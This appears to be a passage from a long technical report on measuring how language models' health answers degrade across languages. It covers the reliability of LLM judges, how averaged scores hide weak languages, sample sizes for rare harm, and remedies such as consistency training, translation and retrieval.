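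Judges are also inconsistent between languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same material in 25 languages and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a separate rater. The average was only about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in lower-resource languages. This is a serious problem for matched question pairs, because a judge could score two equally good answers differently, and the difference would look like correctness drift.

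*HealMed* compared its judge, GPT-5.5, with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. In the table, a concordance of 1 would mean identical scores:

| Language | Experts' mean score (1–5) | Judge's mean score (1–5) | Scores within one point | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

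The judge agreed with the experts most in Thai, the one lower-resource language of the three, so a judge does not always do worse in languages with less text. Agreement in Japanese may be low partly because the experts gave most answers high marks, which leaves little variation for the judge to match. The comparison left out Swahili and Zulu, where the judge found the most unsafe answers.

The judge was too harsh in Chinese and Japanese, but other judges have been too generous. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored 1,238 answers. On two of the four criteria, Gemini's average was about ten times the annotator's (0.57 and 0.51, against 0.05 on both). In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), by contrast, native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave language lessons higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, and the differences were larger in Yoruba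 and Zulu. Researchers therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a standard amount.

Automatic judges can overrate medical answers even when the answers are in English. In *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had models answer, in English, questions that people in Bangladesh had posted online. For questions in standard Bangla, the judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, gave GPT-5 Mini's answers an average score of 80%, while physicians gave them 58%. The physicians rated only 600 answers across eight models and three forms of the questions, so the figures for any one model are rough. Because the answers were in English, a weak command of Bangla can't explain the judge's higher scores.

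### Easier and harder verdicts

Automatic judges agree more closely with people when the verdict is simple. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o and bilingual annotators sorted 3,000 replies into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.63 across languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) used automatic judges to decide whether models had complied with requests for misinformation. The judges usually matched the annotators more than 85% of the time, but did worse in Igbo. Khullar and colleagues had a judge decide whether a model had understood health messages written in Roman letters. It agreed with a person on 95% of the Hindi messages and 75% of the Nepali ones, but they checked only 20 messages in each language.

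As in the Hausa study, a high agreement rate can mislead when harmful answers are rare. If 5 of 100 answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe will agree with physicians 95% of the time and miss all five. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports cases in which judges gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, although their agreement was low after correcting for chance.

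Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges chose the better of two health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges agreed with one another more (average kappa 0.445) than they agreed with people (0.128). The health data combined the human ratings into a single reference, so it can't show how much people disagreed. On a separate set of questions with three human raters each, judges came much closer to people when the criterion was easy to verify.

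The health answers came from a collection built with Indian communities and introduced in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). In that paper, the automatic judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's scores varied about seven times as much relative to their average. Such judges would be little help in finding the few answers that could injure someone.

Researchers often skip the check that would reveal these problems. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 studies that used LLM judges in several languages or in lower-resource ones. Twenty-three compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or a trusted answer key in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight reported no check, and three of those used the judge on lower-resource languages.

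### What a sound measurement requires

A sound test of correctness drift needs questions that people would naturally ask in the language. Fluent speakers can write the questions in Hausa and have experts translate them into English, or medical experts can correct a translation from English, as they did for *HealMed*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety bodies tested two models in ten languages. It concludes that literal translation alone is not enough and recommends adapting prompts to each language and culture. In a matched question pair, however, the adaptation must not change the medical content.

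Graders should use the same answer key for the English question and its translation, and the key should follow the guidelines of the country where the patient lives. A key written for another country might accept chloroquine as a treatment for malaria, which Nigeria's guidelines prohibit.

An LLM judge can do the first round of grading, but fluent speakers, preferably with medical training, should grade a sample in every language tested. Vij and colleagues found that models sometimes gave a warning and then some harmful instructions, and concluded that subtle or mixed answers still need human oversight.

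The sample should include answers that the judge passed, because any harm it missed will be among them. It should also be large enough to detect rare harm. If clinicians find nothing harmful in 100 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed, the true rate of harm among such answers could still be about 3%. At least two people should grade each answer, using a rule agreed in advance for advice that leaves out something essential, because the Hausa raters disagreed about how to grade such advice.

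## How average scores hide the failure

A test in fifteen languages produces thousands of results, which researchers and developers usually condense into a few averages. A model that often gives harmful answers in one language can have a good average, even when the translations are sound and the graders are careful.

### How much one language counts

Suppose a health service tests a chatbot on the questions it receives, 90% of which are in English and 10% in Hindi. The chatbot answers 95% of the English questions correctly and 55% of the Hindi ones:

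overall score = 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%

Nearly half of the Hindi answers are wrong, yet the overall score is only four points below the English score. If Hindi accuracy fell another ten points, the overall score would fall by one point.

The health service could instead count each language equally, however many questions it has. Researchers call this a macro-average. Here it would be 75%, which is low enough to cause alarm. But the more languages a test covers, the less each one affects the macro-average. If a model scores 92% in fourteen languages and 55% in a fifteenth, the result is:

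(14 × 92% + 55%) ÷ 15 = 89.5%

A shortfall of 37 points in one language has lowered the average by 2.5.

Multilingual benchmarks mostly report a score for each language and an unweighted mean, according to *DEPART*. But Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, note that many benchmarks publish only results averaged across languages, so a reader can't tell which languages a model handles poorly.

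Averaging over several tests causes a different problem if the tests don't cover the same languages. In the results that Hu and colleagues reanalysed, Haitian Creole appeared in only one test, an easy one on which GPT-4 scored 99.6 in English. A simple average therefore put Haitian Creole among the ten languages that models handled best. When the researchers adjusted for each test's difficulty, it dropped to 34th.

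### Qwen and Gemma

Two open models in *HealMed*, the medical test in nine languages, have almost the same macro-average but very different resource gaps. Six of the nine languages are higher-resource and three are lower-resource, so the mean for each group follows from the published figures:

higher-resource mean = overall mean + gap ÷ 3

lower-resource mean = overall mean − 2 × gap ÷ 3

| Model | Overall mean | Resource gap | Higher-resource mean | Lower-resource mean |
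|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.0% | 26.8 points | 73.9% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.3% | 9.7 points | 68.5% | 58.8% |

Qwen is about 5 points better than Gemma in the higher-resource languages and about 12 points worse in the others. The near-tie in their averages depends on which languages the researchers chose. Adding a tenth language would have put Qwen slightly ahead if each model matched its higher-resource mean in that language, but would have put Gemma ahead by more than a point if each matched its lower-resource mean.

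The group means also hide that Qwen beats Gemma in Thai, by 70.4% to 65.4%. Qwen's lower-resource mean is low because of Swahili and especially Zulu, where it got 25.7% of the answers right and Gemma got 49.8%. Someone who used the lower-resource means to choose a model for Thai patients would pick Gemma, which is weaker in Thai.

Averaging over models can mislead in the same way. Models lost an average of 28.9 points in Zulu, but few lost close to that amount. The middle half of the models' scores spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 points in Zulu.

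### Equal scores on different questions

A model can have the same score in two languages and still fail in only one of them on many questions. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 matched question pairs correctly in English and 90 correctly in Hindi. It may have missed the same ten questions in both languages, or it may have missed a different ten in each:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
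| Right in English | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong in English | 10 | 0 |

The two scores only set limits on how many questions the model got right in English and wrong in Hindi:

fewest = English score − Hindi score, or zero if that is negative

most = English score or (100% − Hindi score), whichever is smaller

A model that scores 90% in both English and another language could answer anywhere from zero to ten questions in a hundred correctly in English but incorrectly in the other language. If its errors in the two languages were unrelated, the expected number would be nine.

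On medical exam questions, Mistral Small 3.2 scored only 7 points lower in Arabic than in English. But it got about 17 of every 100 questions right in English and wrong in Arabic, and the reverse was true for about 10. The 7-point gap is the difference between those two numbers, so it is less than half the number of questions on which a patient would have been better off asking in English. This shows up only in the results for individual questions.

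### Useless and harmful answers on one scale

On the Hausa study's scale, which runs from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one, a model that gave 60 useless answers would average zero. So would a model that gave 20 correct answers and 40 harmful ones:

(20 × 2 + 40 × −1) ÷ 60 = 0

The second model is far more dangerous, because patients might well keep using it.

*HealMed* has a similar problem with its open questions, because the overall score is the mean of five marks out of 5, only one of which is for safety. An answer with the lowest mark for safety and full marks for everything else would score 4.2. Such an answer is unlikely, since dangerous advice should also lose marks for appropriateness, but a safety mark of 1 and four marks of 4 would still give a score of 3.4. Measuring the share of answers with a safety mark of 2 or lower avoids this problem.

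### Percentages of the English score

Some developers report each language as a percentage of the model's English score. If a model scores 90% in English and "80% of English" in Hindi, its Hindi score is 0.80 × 90% = 72%. A Hindi speaker then gets 28 wrong answers in a hundred, nearly three times the 10 an English speaker gets. If the English score were 60%, the same "80% of English" would mean 52 wrong answers in Hindi and 40 in English. Without the English score, a reader can't tell these cases apart.

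Guessing also raises the percentage on multiple-choice tests. A model that understood no Hindi could still score 25% on four-option questions, which is 28% of an English score of 90%.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives results for four current models in 14 languages other than English. The test is Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages of a well-known multiple-choice test covering many subjects. All scores are percentages of the model's own English score, which the page does not give. The table below adds the average of the 14 languages and, in the last column, the number of errors that the Yoruba score would imply if each model had scored 90% in English:

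| Model | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Average of 14 languages | Errors per 100 questions in Yoruba, if 10 in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.4% | 11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 16 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 96.3% | 22 |

On average, Haiku 5.5 scores about 3 points behind Fable 5.2, but in Yoruba it is 11.5 points behind. A company that chose Haiku for Yoruba speakers because it was cheaper could get twice as many errors as in English. Fable's losses are small in every language listed, which is good evidence that the strongest models have nearly closed the gap between languages on questions of this kind.

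The scores may still be somewhat better than ordinary users would get, because Anthropic ran every model at its highest effort setting. Anthropic also left out up to 1.7% of the questions for each score, because safety filters blocked them or the model did not answer. Fable's loss in Yoruba is only 1.5%, so it could roughly double if the missing questions were mostly in Yoruba and counted as errors.

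The table does not include Hausa or Zulu, and a model that scores well in Yoruba or Swahili may not score well in Zulu. In *HealMed*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 reached 95% of its English score in Swahili but only 89% in Zulu. The Hindi score may also not apply to Hindi written in Roman letters, since Anthropic advises developers to submit text in a language's native script.

Even Fable's Hindi score, at 99.4% of its English score, leaves room for correctness drift. If the English score were 90%, the Hindi score would be about 89.5%, and the model could have answered between 0.5% and 10.5% of the questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Hindi. A strong model probably makes many of the same mistakes in both languages, so the true figure is likely well below 10.5%, but the published scores aren't enough to determine it.

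A multiple-choice score also cannot show how often a model gives harmful answers, because a wrong historical date and a fatal dose count equally as errors. The options include the correct answer, which a patient's question does not. And because the model only chooses a letter, the test does not check whether the model can explain a treatment in Yoruba or would contradict a patient who believes that feeling well means being cured.

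### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a test that awards points to written health answers for meeting criteria. Written answers are closer to what a patient receives. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on the main version, 36.6 out of 100 on a harder one and 64.7 out of 100 on one for clinicians. OpenAI doesn't split these scores by language, so they don't show whether the model's advice is worse in Hindi than in English.

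Splitting the published scores by language would not make them comparable, because OpenAI adjusts them for length. On the main version, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. The same advice usually takes far fewer characters in Chinese than in English. If an English answer had 2,000 characters and an equally good Chinese one had 1,000, the Chinese answer would score about 6 points higher just because of its script. A fair comparison would need the unadjusted scores or a separate length standard for each language.

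OpenAI has published separate scores for different languages before. In 2024, it worked with outside researchers to build tests for GPT-4o in five African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On translated multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 75.4% in Hausa and 65.8% in Yoruba. These scores are now old, but because they were listed by language, a Hausa speaker could see that the model made about five times as many errors in Hausa as in English.

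Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026), a model card, reports safety in other languages as a change from the previous model. The score on an automatic test "across multiple languages" got worse by 5.4 percentage points, while the score on the general text safety test improved by 0.4. The card doesn't name the languages or give a starting level for either test. If the score is the share of answers that break Google's rules, the multilingual figure could have nearly quadrupled, from 2% to 7.4%, or risen by about an eighth, from 40% to 45.4%. Readers can't work out the level from older cards, because Google has changed its tests and warns against comparing the results.

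The single figure could also hide a much larger change in one language. If the test weighted ten languages equally, a 54-point rise in one and no change in the other nine would produce the same 5.4-point average rise.

Google DeepMind calls the change slight. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This is reassuring about the worst cases, although the card does not give the number of answers they read in each language. The test also checks for breaches of content rules, which may not include an ordinary mistake about tuberculosis treatment. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer card, for Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, so the September card does not cover everything Google now reports.

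### Better measures on one small table

Several other measures would make the failure easier to see. Suppose a model answers 100 health questions in four languages, and clinicians grade every answer:

| Language | Correct | Right in English but wrong in this language | Harmful answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | – | – |
| Spanish | 88 | 6 | 1 |
| Hindi | 84 | 10 | 6 |
| Hausa | 58 | 36 | 3 |

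The macro-average is 80%, which suggests a fairly good model.

The worst-language score is 58%, for Hausa. A developer who chose between models by this score would pick the one that does best in its weakest language, instead of the one with the best average. *DEPART* traces this proposal to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it. The score is easy to understand, but it leaves out the other languages, so Hindi could fall from 84% to 60% without changing it.

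Measures of spread use more of the table. The simplest is the range, 90 − 58 = 32 points. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, by the mean itself:

12.9 ÷ 80 = 0.16

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one language has nearly all of the total score. For these four languages it is 0.08, which seems close to equality, even though the error rate in Hausa is more than four times that in English. *DEPART* found the same problem with real models. Even the model with the lowest Gini coefficient had an average gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of its mean score.

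A bad model can also do well on spread. A model that scored 50% in all four languages would have a spread of zero, the same as one that scored 95% in all four. A developer could reduce the spread by making the English answers worse. One remedy, following the economist Amartya Sen, is to multiply the mean by (1 − Gini). This gives 74 for the model in the table and 50 for the model that scored 50% in every language.

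Hu and colleagues proposed a more elaborate measure. They divided a model's score by the score a typical model would get on the same test in the same language, then calculated the coefficient of variation of these ratios. They applied the measure to published results for 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets, and found that models with better overall scores were not always more even across languages. Two small, older models, mT5-Base and mBERT, scored lower overall than GPT-4 but were more even. But among OpenAI's models, the newer ones were both better and more even.

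Dividing a model's score by a typical model's score makes comparisons between tests fairer, but the ratio is a poor guide to safety. If a typical model gets 30% of Hausa questions right, a model that also gets 30% right has a ratio of 1 and appears to be doing as well as it should, even though a patient asking those questions would usually get a wrong answer.

The measure that comes closest to distributed misalignment is the rate of harmful answers in a language among the questions the model got right in English:

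conditional harm rate = harmful in this language and right in English ÷ right in English

In the table this is 1 ÷ 90 = 1.1% for Spanish, 6 ÷ 90 = 6.7% for Hindi and 3 ÷ 90 = 3.3% for Hausa. Hausa has by far the lowest accuracy, but the rate of harm is twice as high in Hindi. In this example, most of the wrong Hausa answers are unusable text that few people would act on, while most of the wrong Hindi answers are fluent and dangerous. A developer who looked only at accuracy would work on Hausa and fail to fix the more dangerous problem in Hindi.

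The conditional harm rate needs a baseline, because a model that answers a question correctly in English may still give a harmful answer when asked again in English. A tester can measure this baseline by repeating the 90 correctly answered questions in English. If 2 of the 90 second answers were harmful, only about 4 of the 6 harmful Hindi answers would be attributable to the language.

The conditional harm rate also leaves out questions that the model got wrong in English. A model that told tuberculosis patients to stop treatment early in every language would have a conditional harm rate of zero on that question, so testers should report the total rate of harm in each language as well.

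### How many answers it takes to find rare harm

A small test can easily miss harmful answers altogether. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, and the questions are a random sample, the chance of finding none in n answers is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 100 answers is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who finds nothing harmful in 100 answers can therefore rule out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. For n answers with none harmful, the limit is about 3 ÷ n.

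| True rate of harm | Chance that 100 answers contain none | Answers needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Even a low rate of harmful answers matters when many people ask questions. If 150 million people each asked one health question a week in a language other than English, and 0.1% of the answers were harmful, 150,000 people a week would get a harmful answer.

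The conditional harm rate counts only questions that the model answered correctly in English. If it gets 90% right, a tester needs about 333 questions to obtain 299 usable ones, and someone has to read the answers in every language. Pooling the languages does not reduce the work, because finding no harm in 100 answers in each of ten languages puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the harm rate for the ten together, but the limit for each language is still 3%. A tester could also get 300 answers by asking the same twelve questions 25 times each, but would learn little about how the model answers other questions.

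These numbers apply only if graders recognise every harmful answer. If they miss half, the tester needs about twice as many answers. Comparing two languages takes even more, and a tester would need roughly 800 answers in each to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate of harmful answers in English from a 3% rate in Hindi. Most of the tests of health answers across languages are smaller than that, including *HealMed*, which has 400 open questions per language.

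### When an average is enough

Averages have an advantage over separate scores because chance affects them less. On 75 questions, the size of several of the *HealMed* datasets, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score within about 7 points of it. If the model were equally good in 20 languages, its lowest score would typically be about 83 or 84%, which could be mistaken for a real weakness. The average of the 20 scores would usually be within 2 points of the truth. A tester should confirm a low score with new questions before acting on it. Many scores will still be low on the new questions, because the languages that are hard for one model are mostly hard for others. *DEPART* measured this agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and found a median of about 0.75.

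Averages can also be a fair guide to which model is better. On tests of understanding, *DEPART* attributes 67% of the variation in scores to the model itself, so a model that does well overall tends to do well in most languages and tests. On reasoning tests, however, 46% of the variation came from particular models doing well or badly on particular tests, and the paper recommends reporting each test separately. In *HealMed*, the five proprietary models had both the highest averages and the smallest gaps, so choosing by average would have produced a good shortlist. Choosing by average would not have worked among the other models, where Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on had the highest average but a gap of 21.7 points.

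An average ranks two models correctly for everyone only if one of them is better in every language. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights. The scores that OpenAI published with GPT-4o include both cases:

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba | Average of all six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 83.5% | 28.8% | 31.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9% | 76.9% | 58.5% | 43.8% | 58.9% |
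| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 86.5% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 77.3% |

GPT-4o beat the other two models in all six languages, so it would rank first however the languages were weighted. GPT-4o mini had a much higher average than GPT-4 but did worse in Swahili, so a clinic in Tanzania choosing between those two by average score would have chosen the wrong one.

An average weighted by real use is also the right figure for estimating total errors. The health service with 91% overall can expect about 9 wrong answers in every 100. But half of those errors would fall on the tenth of its users who write in Hindi, so a service that must be safe for every user has to set a separate minimum standard for Hindi.

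## Remedies and what they achieve

Developers can train a model to give the same answer in every language, or translate each question into English before the model answers it. They can also supply the model with vetted documents, pass difficult questions to a stronger model, and test the model in each language before offering that language to users. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, so it shows more about accuracy than about harmful advice.

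### Training a model to agree with itself

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called direct consistency optimization (DCO). Under its definition, a model is consistent across English and Hausa if asking it a question in Hausa produces the same answers, with the same probabilities, as translating the question into English, having the model answer in English, and translating the answer back into Hausa.

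The training minimises:

loss = distance from the original model − β × agreement with the round trip

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It keeps the model near its starting point. The agreement is the average log-probability that the original model's round trip gives to the new model's answers, and β sets how much this counts in each language. The loss has an exact solution:

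new probability in Hausa ∝ old probability in Hausa × (old probability in English)^β

The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 100%. Swapping the languages gives the formula for English. DCO trains the model directly towards these probabilities. It needs matched question pairs and translated candidate answers, but no answer key.

The lack of an answer key is convenient but risky. In this invented example, the model chooses between "six months" (correct) and "two months" for the length of tuberculosis treatment. The table gives its probability of answering "six months". Equal weights mean β = 1 in both languages, and favouring English means β = 0.1 for English and 10 for Hausa.

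| Case | Before: English | Before: Hausa | Equal weights: both languages | Favouring English: English | Favouring English: Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right in English | 90% | 40% | 86% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Sure and wrong in Hausa | 55% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 65% |
| Right only in Hausa | 40% | 80% | 73% | 43% | 6% |

With equal weights, both languages get the answer from the language in which the model is more confident. This corrects the Hausa answer in the top row, but in the middle row it makes the English answer wrong as well. The model would then no longer show distributed misalignment, but it would endanger patients in both languages. Giving English more weight avoids this but makes a correct Hausa answer in the bottom row wrong.

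An experiment with English and Swahili shows the same risk. Consistency here is a score out of 100 for how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages, and it began at 49.4:

| Weights | Consistency after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Favouring Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
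| Favouring English | 56.6 | about the same | +4.2 points |

The weights that produced the most agreement also did the most damage to accuracy.

DCO still usually raises accuracy, and Liu and colleagues think this is because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On a general knowledge test, the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of Qwen2.5 14B's answers was 0.98 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. Confident correct answers therefore replace uncertain wrong ones, although a confident wrong answer can also spread across languages.

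### How the training methods compare

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested DCO against other methods on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. One alternative takes English as the model to follow. When the English answer differs from the answer in another language, the method translates the English answer and trains the model to prefer it. The table gives the range of changes, in points, across the three models, whether they trained on English and one other language or on all the languages together:

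| Test | DCO: consistency | DCO: accuracy | Following English: consistency | Following English: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual sentences | +11.2 to +20.4 | +11.0 to +19.6 | +1.3 to +21.0 | +1.1 to +18.1 |
| General knowledge, four options | +7.3 to +12.1 | −0.4 to +2.5 | −7.9 to +5.3 | −11.3 to −0.3 |
| Common sense, five options | +6.2 to +15.8 | +2.6 to +5.8 | −7.2 to +0.9 | −13.4 to +0.4 |

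DCO made every model more consistent on every test. Accuracy rose as much as consistency did on factual sentences but barely changed on general knowledge. Following English lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the common-sense test by 12.6 points when it trained on language pairs and by 13.4 points when it trained on all languages together. Qi and colleagues suggest that the method works better for answers that carry meaning, such as the name of a city, than for option letters.

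Another method takes a vote among a model's answers in different languages and trains the model towards the winning answer. This changed accuracy by about 2 points at most. The winning answer was correct only 39 to 60% of the time, because the models handled many of the languages badly.

The clearest case of answers becoming more consistent but less accurate came from a method that changes hidden states while the model runs. After the researchers fitted it on factual sentences and applied it to the general knowledge test, the consistency of Aya Expanse 8B rose by 26.5 points, while its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model chose the same letter for nearly every question.

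The gains from training also transferred poorly to new kinds of question. Training on factual sentences barely helped on the general knowledge test, while training with DCO on the common-sense test raised consistency there by 4 to 7 points, probably because both tests use lettered answer options. Liu and colleagues found better transfer between subjects within a single test. After training on 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5 14B gained 3.8 points on anatomy and 7.0 on medical genetics in languages other than English. A developer who wants better answers for tuberculosis patients should probably train on questions similar to the ones those patients ask.

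Patients' questions also don't come with a list of possible answers. When von Rad and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B for free-form answers, training with DCO changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Their own method, unlike DCO, uses an answer key. It gives a point for each of twelve languages in which the model is right, takes away half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and adds a point if all twelve are right. This training raised free-form accuracy by 9.4 percentage points in the training languages and by 8.2 in others. But the better method depends on the model. With OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, training the other languages to follow English worked best and added 11.8 percentage points.

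On multiple-choice questions, DCO raised the share of facts that Qwen2.5 7B got right in all twelve languages from 5.3% to 11.8%. It also raised the share that the model got wrong in all twelve from 1.7% to 3.0%, and both increases improve a consistency score.

### Does it erase differences that should remain?

The right answer to whether to tip at a restaurant is usually yes in English and no in Japanese, because customs differ. Training models to give the same answers in every language could remove such differences, so Qi and colleagues trained models on questions that have the same answer everywhere, then tested them on questions about local customs and facts.

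DCO did little damage. On questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian, it changed Qwen2.5's accuracy by less than 2 points in any language. In a harder test, the models wrote their own answers and had to infer the country from the language. Average accuracy outside English fell in six of nine combinations of model and training set. Four of those falls were under 1 point, and the largest was 4.3 points.

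This result is good partly because the training data contained few questions like the one about voting age, where the correct answer depends on the country.

### Translating the question into English

Translation leaves the model unchanged. Software translates the patient's Hausa question into English, the model answers in English, and the software translates the answer back. At best, the patient gets answers as good as the model's English ones.

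This matters far more for weak models than for strong ones. On the fixed-answer questions in *HealMed*, Qwen2.5 72B scored 77.0% in English and 25.7% in Zulu, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7% and 80.9%. If a badly translated question always led to a wrong answer, translation would help only when:

share of questions translated well enough > Zulu score ÷ English score

Translation has to be right more than 33% of the time to help Qwen and more than 91% of the time to help Gemini. Written answers also have to be translated back. Software that got 95% of texts right in each direction would get both right about 90% of the time, which would help Qwen a great deal but would not help Gemini. These figures are calculations rather than test results, and they don't account for bad translations that still lead to a right answer.

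A small local model can't reliably do the translation itself. Lu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B often failed to translate single words, even in higher-resource languages.

Errors in drug names and doses are especially dangerous because a doctor who checks only the English text can miss them. Suppose a tuberculosis patient misspells rifampicin and the translation software turns it into rifaximin, an antibiotic that people take for three days against traveller's diarrhoea. The model replies that three days are enough, which is correct for rifaximin. Or suppose a patient writes "I take two tablets, is that right?" and the software writes "one tablet". The model confirms the dose, and the patient goes on taking double. Local remedies such as *agbo* cause a different problem, because they may have no English name.

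*Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had reviewers check translations for errors in the disease's name, its severity, and the side of the body, and confirm that the correct answer was still correct. This kind of review is possible for a test but too slow for a chatbot that replies within seconds.

Developers can move translation to an earlier stage, when people have time to check it. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) machine-translated English medical questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, for tuning. A native speaker separately translated 50 of the pairs. Such a sample can reveal common mistakes before they reach patients, but it cannot reveal every wrong dose in the collection.

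Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, object to the related practice of translating text into English for safety filtering. They accept that this catches obvious violations, but argue that it adds delay and cost for people with slow connections and can remove the local context that a filter needs to recognise harm. Translating a medical question can also remove its context.

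### Answering from vetted documents

A service can also search a collection of approved health documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt for the model to base its answer on. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) used such prompts for clinical cases in English, Spanish and French, with instructions to analyse the documents before choosing an answer.

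With such a system, the model doesn't have to recall the six-month rule in Hausa. A health ministry can also choose the documents, so that a Nigerian service follows Nigerian guidelines.

Schlicht and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia passages in the prompt changed the answers. In the US voting study, chatbots gave fewer complete answers when they cited no source. Neither study followed patients. To find out whether a health service of this kind is safer, researchers would have to grade its answers to real questions in each language, with and without the documents.

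The documents also have to exist. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) assembled 22 American leaflets about vaccines and cancer that had professional translations in eight languages. These included Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which are lower-resource languages, so such documents can exist even where digital text is scarce if an institution pays for translators. A clinic in northern Nigeria would need a similar collection in Hausa, on malaria and tuberculosis, and someone to update it when the guidelines change.

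Even with good documents, the search may fail on Hindi typed in Roman letters, and a small model may be unable to interpret the Hausa passage it receives. Questions based on false assumptions are harder still. A search for "Which herbs should replace my chemotherapy?" may return approved pages about herbs, none of which mentions that herbs can't replace chemotherapy. Showing patients the approved passage next to the model's answer would at least let them notice a contradiction.

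### Sending hard questions to a larger model

Large models cost more to run, so some services let a small model answer first and send a question to a larger one only when the small model's confidence seems low. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2.

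The rule measures confidence by a margin:

margin = probability of the top answer − probability of the second answer

If the small model gives its top two answers 48% and 40%, the margin is 8 points and the question probably goes to the larger model. If it gives them 85% and 10%, the margin is 75 points and the system keeps the small model's answer.

The rule worked moderately well for reading comprehension and for sorting texts by topic. When it sent half of the questions to the larger model, accuracy was 1.4 to 5.6 points higher than when that half was picked at random. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the task closest to answering a medical question, confidence was almost useless. Of the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63 to 86% were wrong.

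If the small model gave a confident wrong answer about tuberculosis, the question would therefore not go to a larger model. The larger models also helped little on this test, since they answered only 24 to 29% of the questions correctly.

Hossen and colleagues also checked how the rule treated each language. The table gives averages over all three tests and all three families, with half of the questions going to the larger model. In the last column, each language sends the same share:

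| Language | Share sent to the larger model | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

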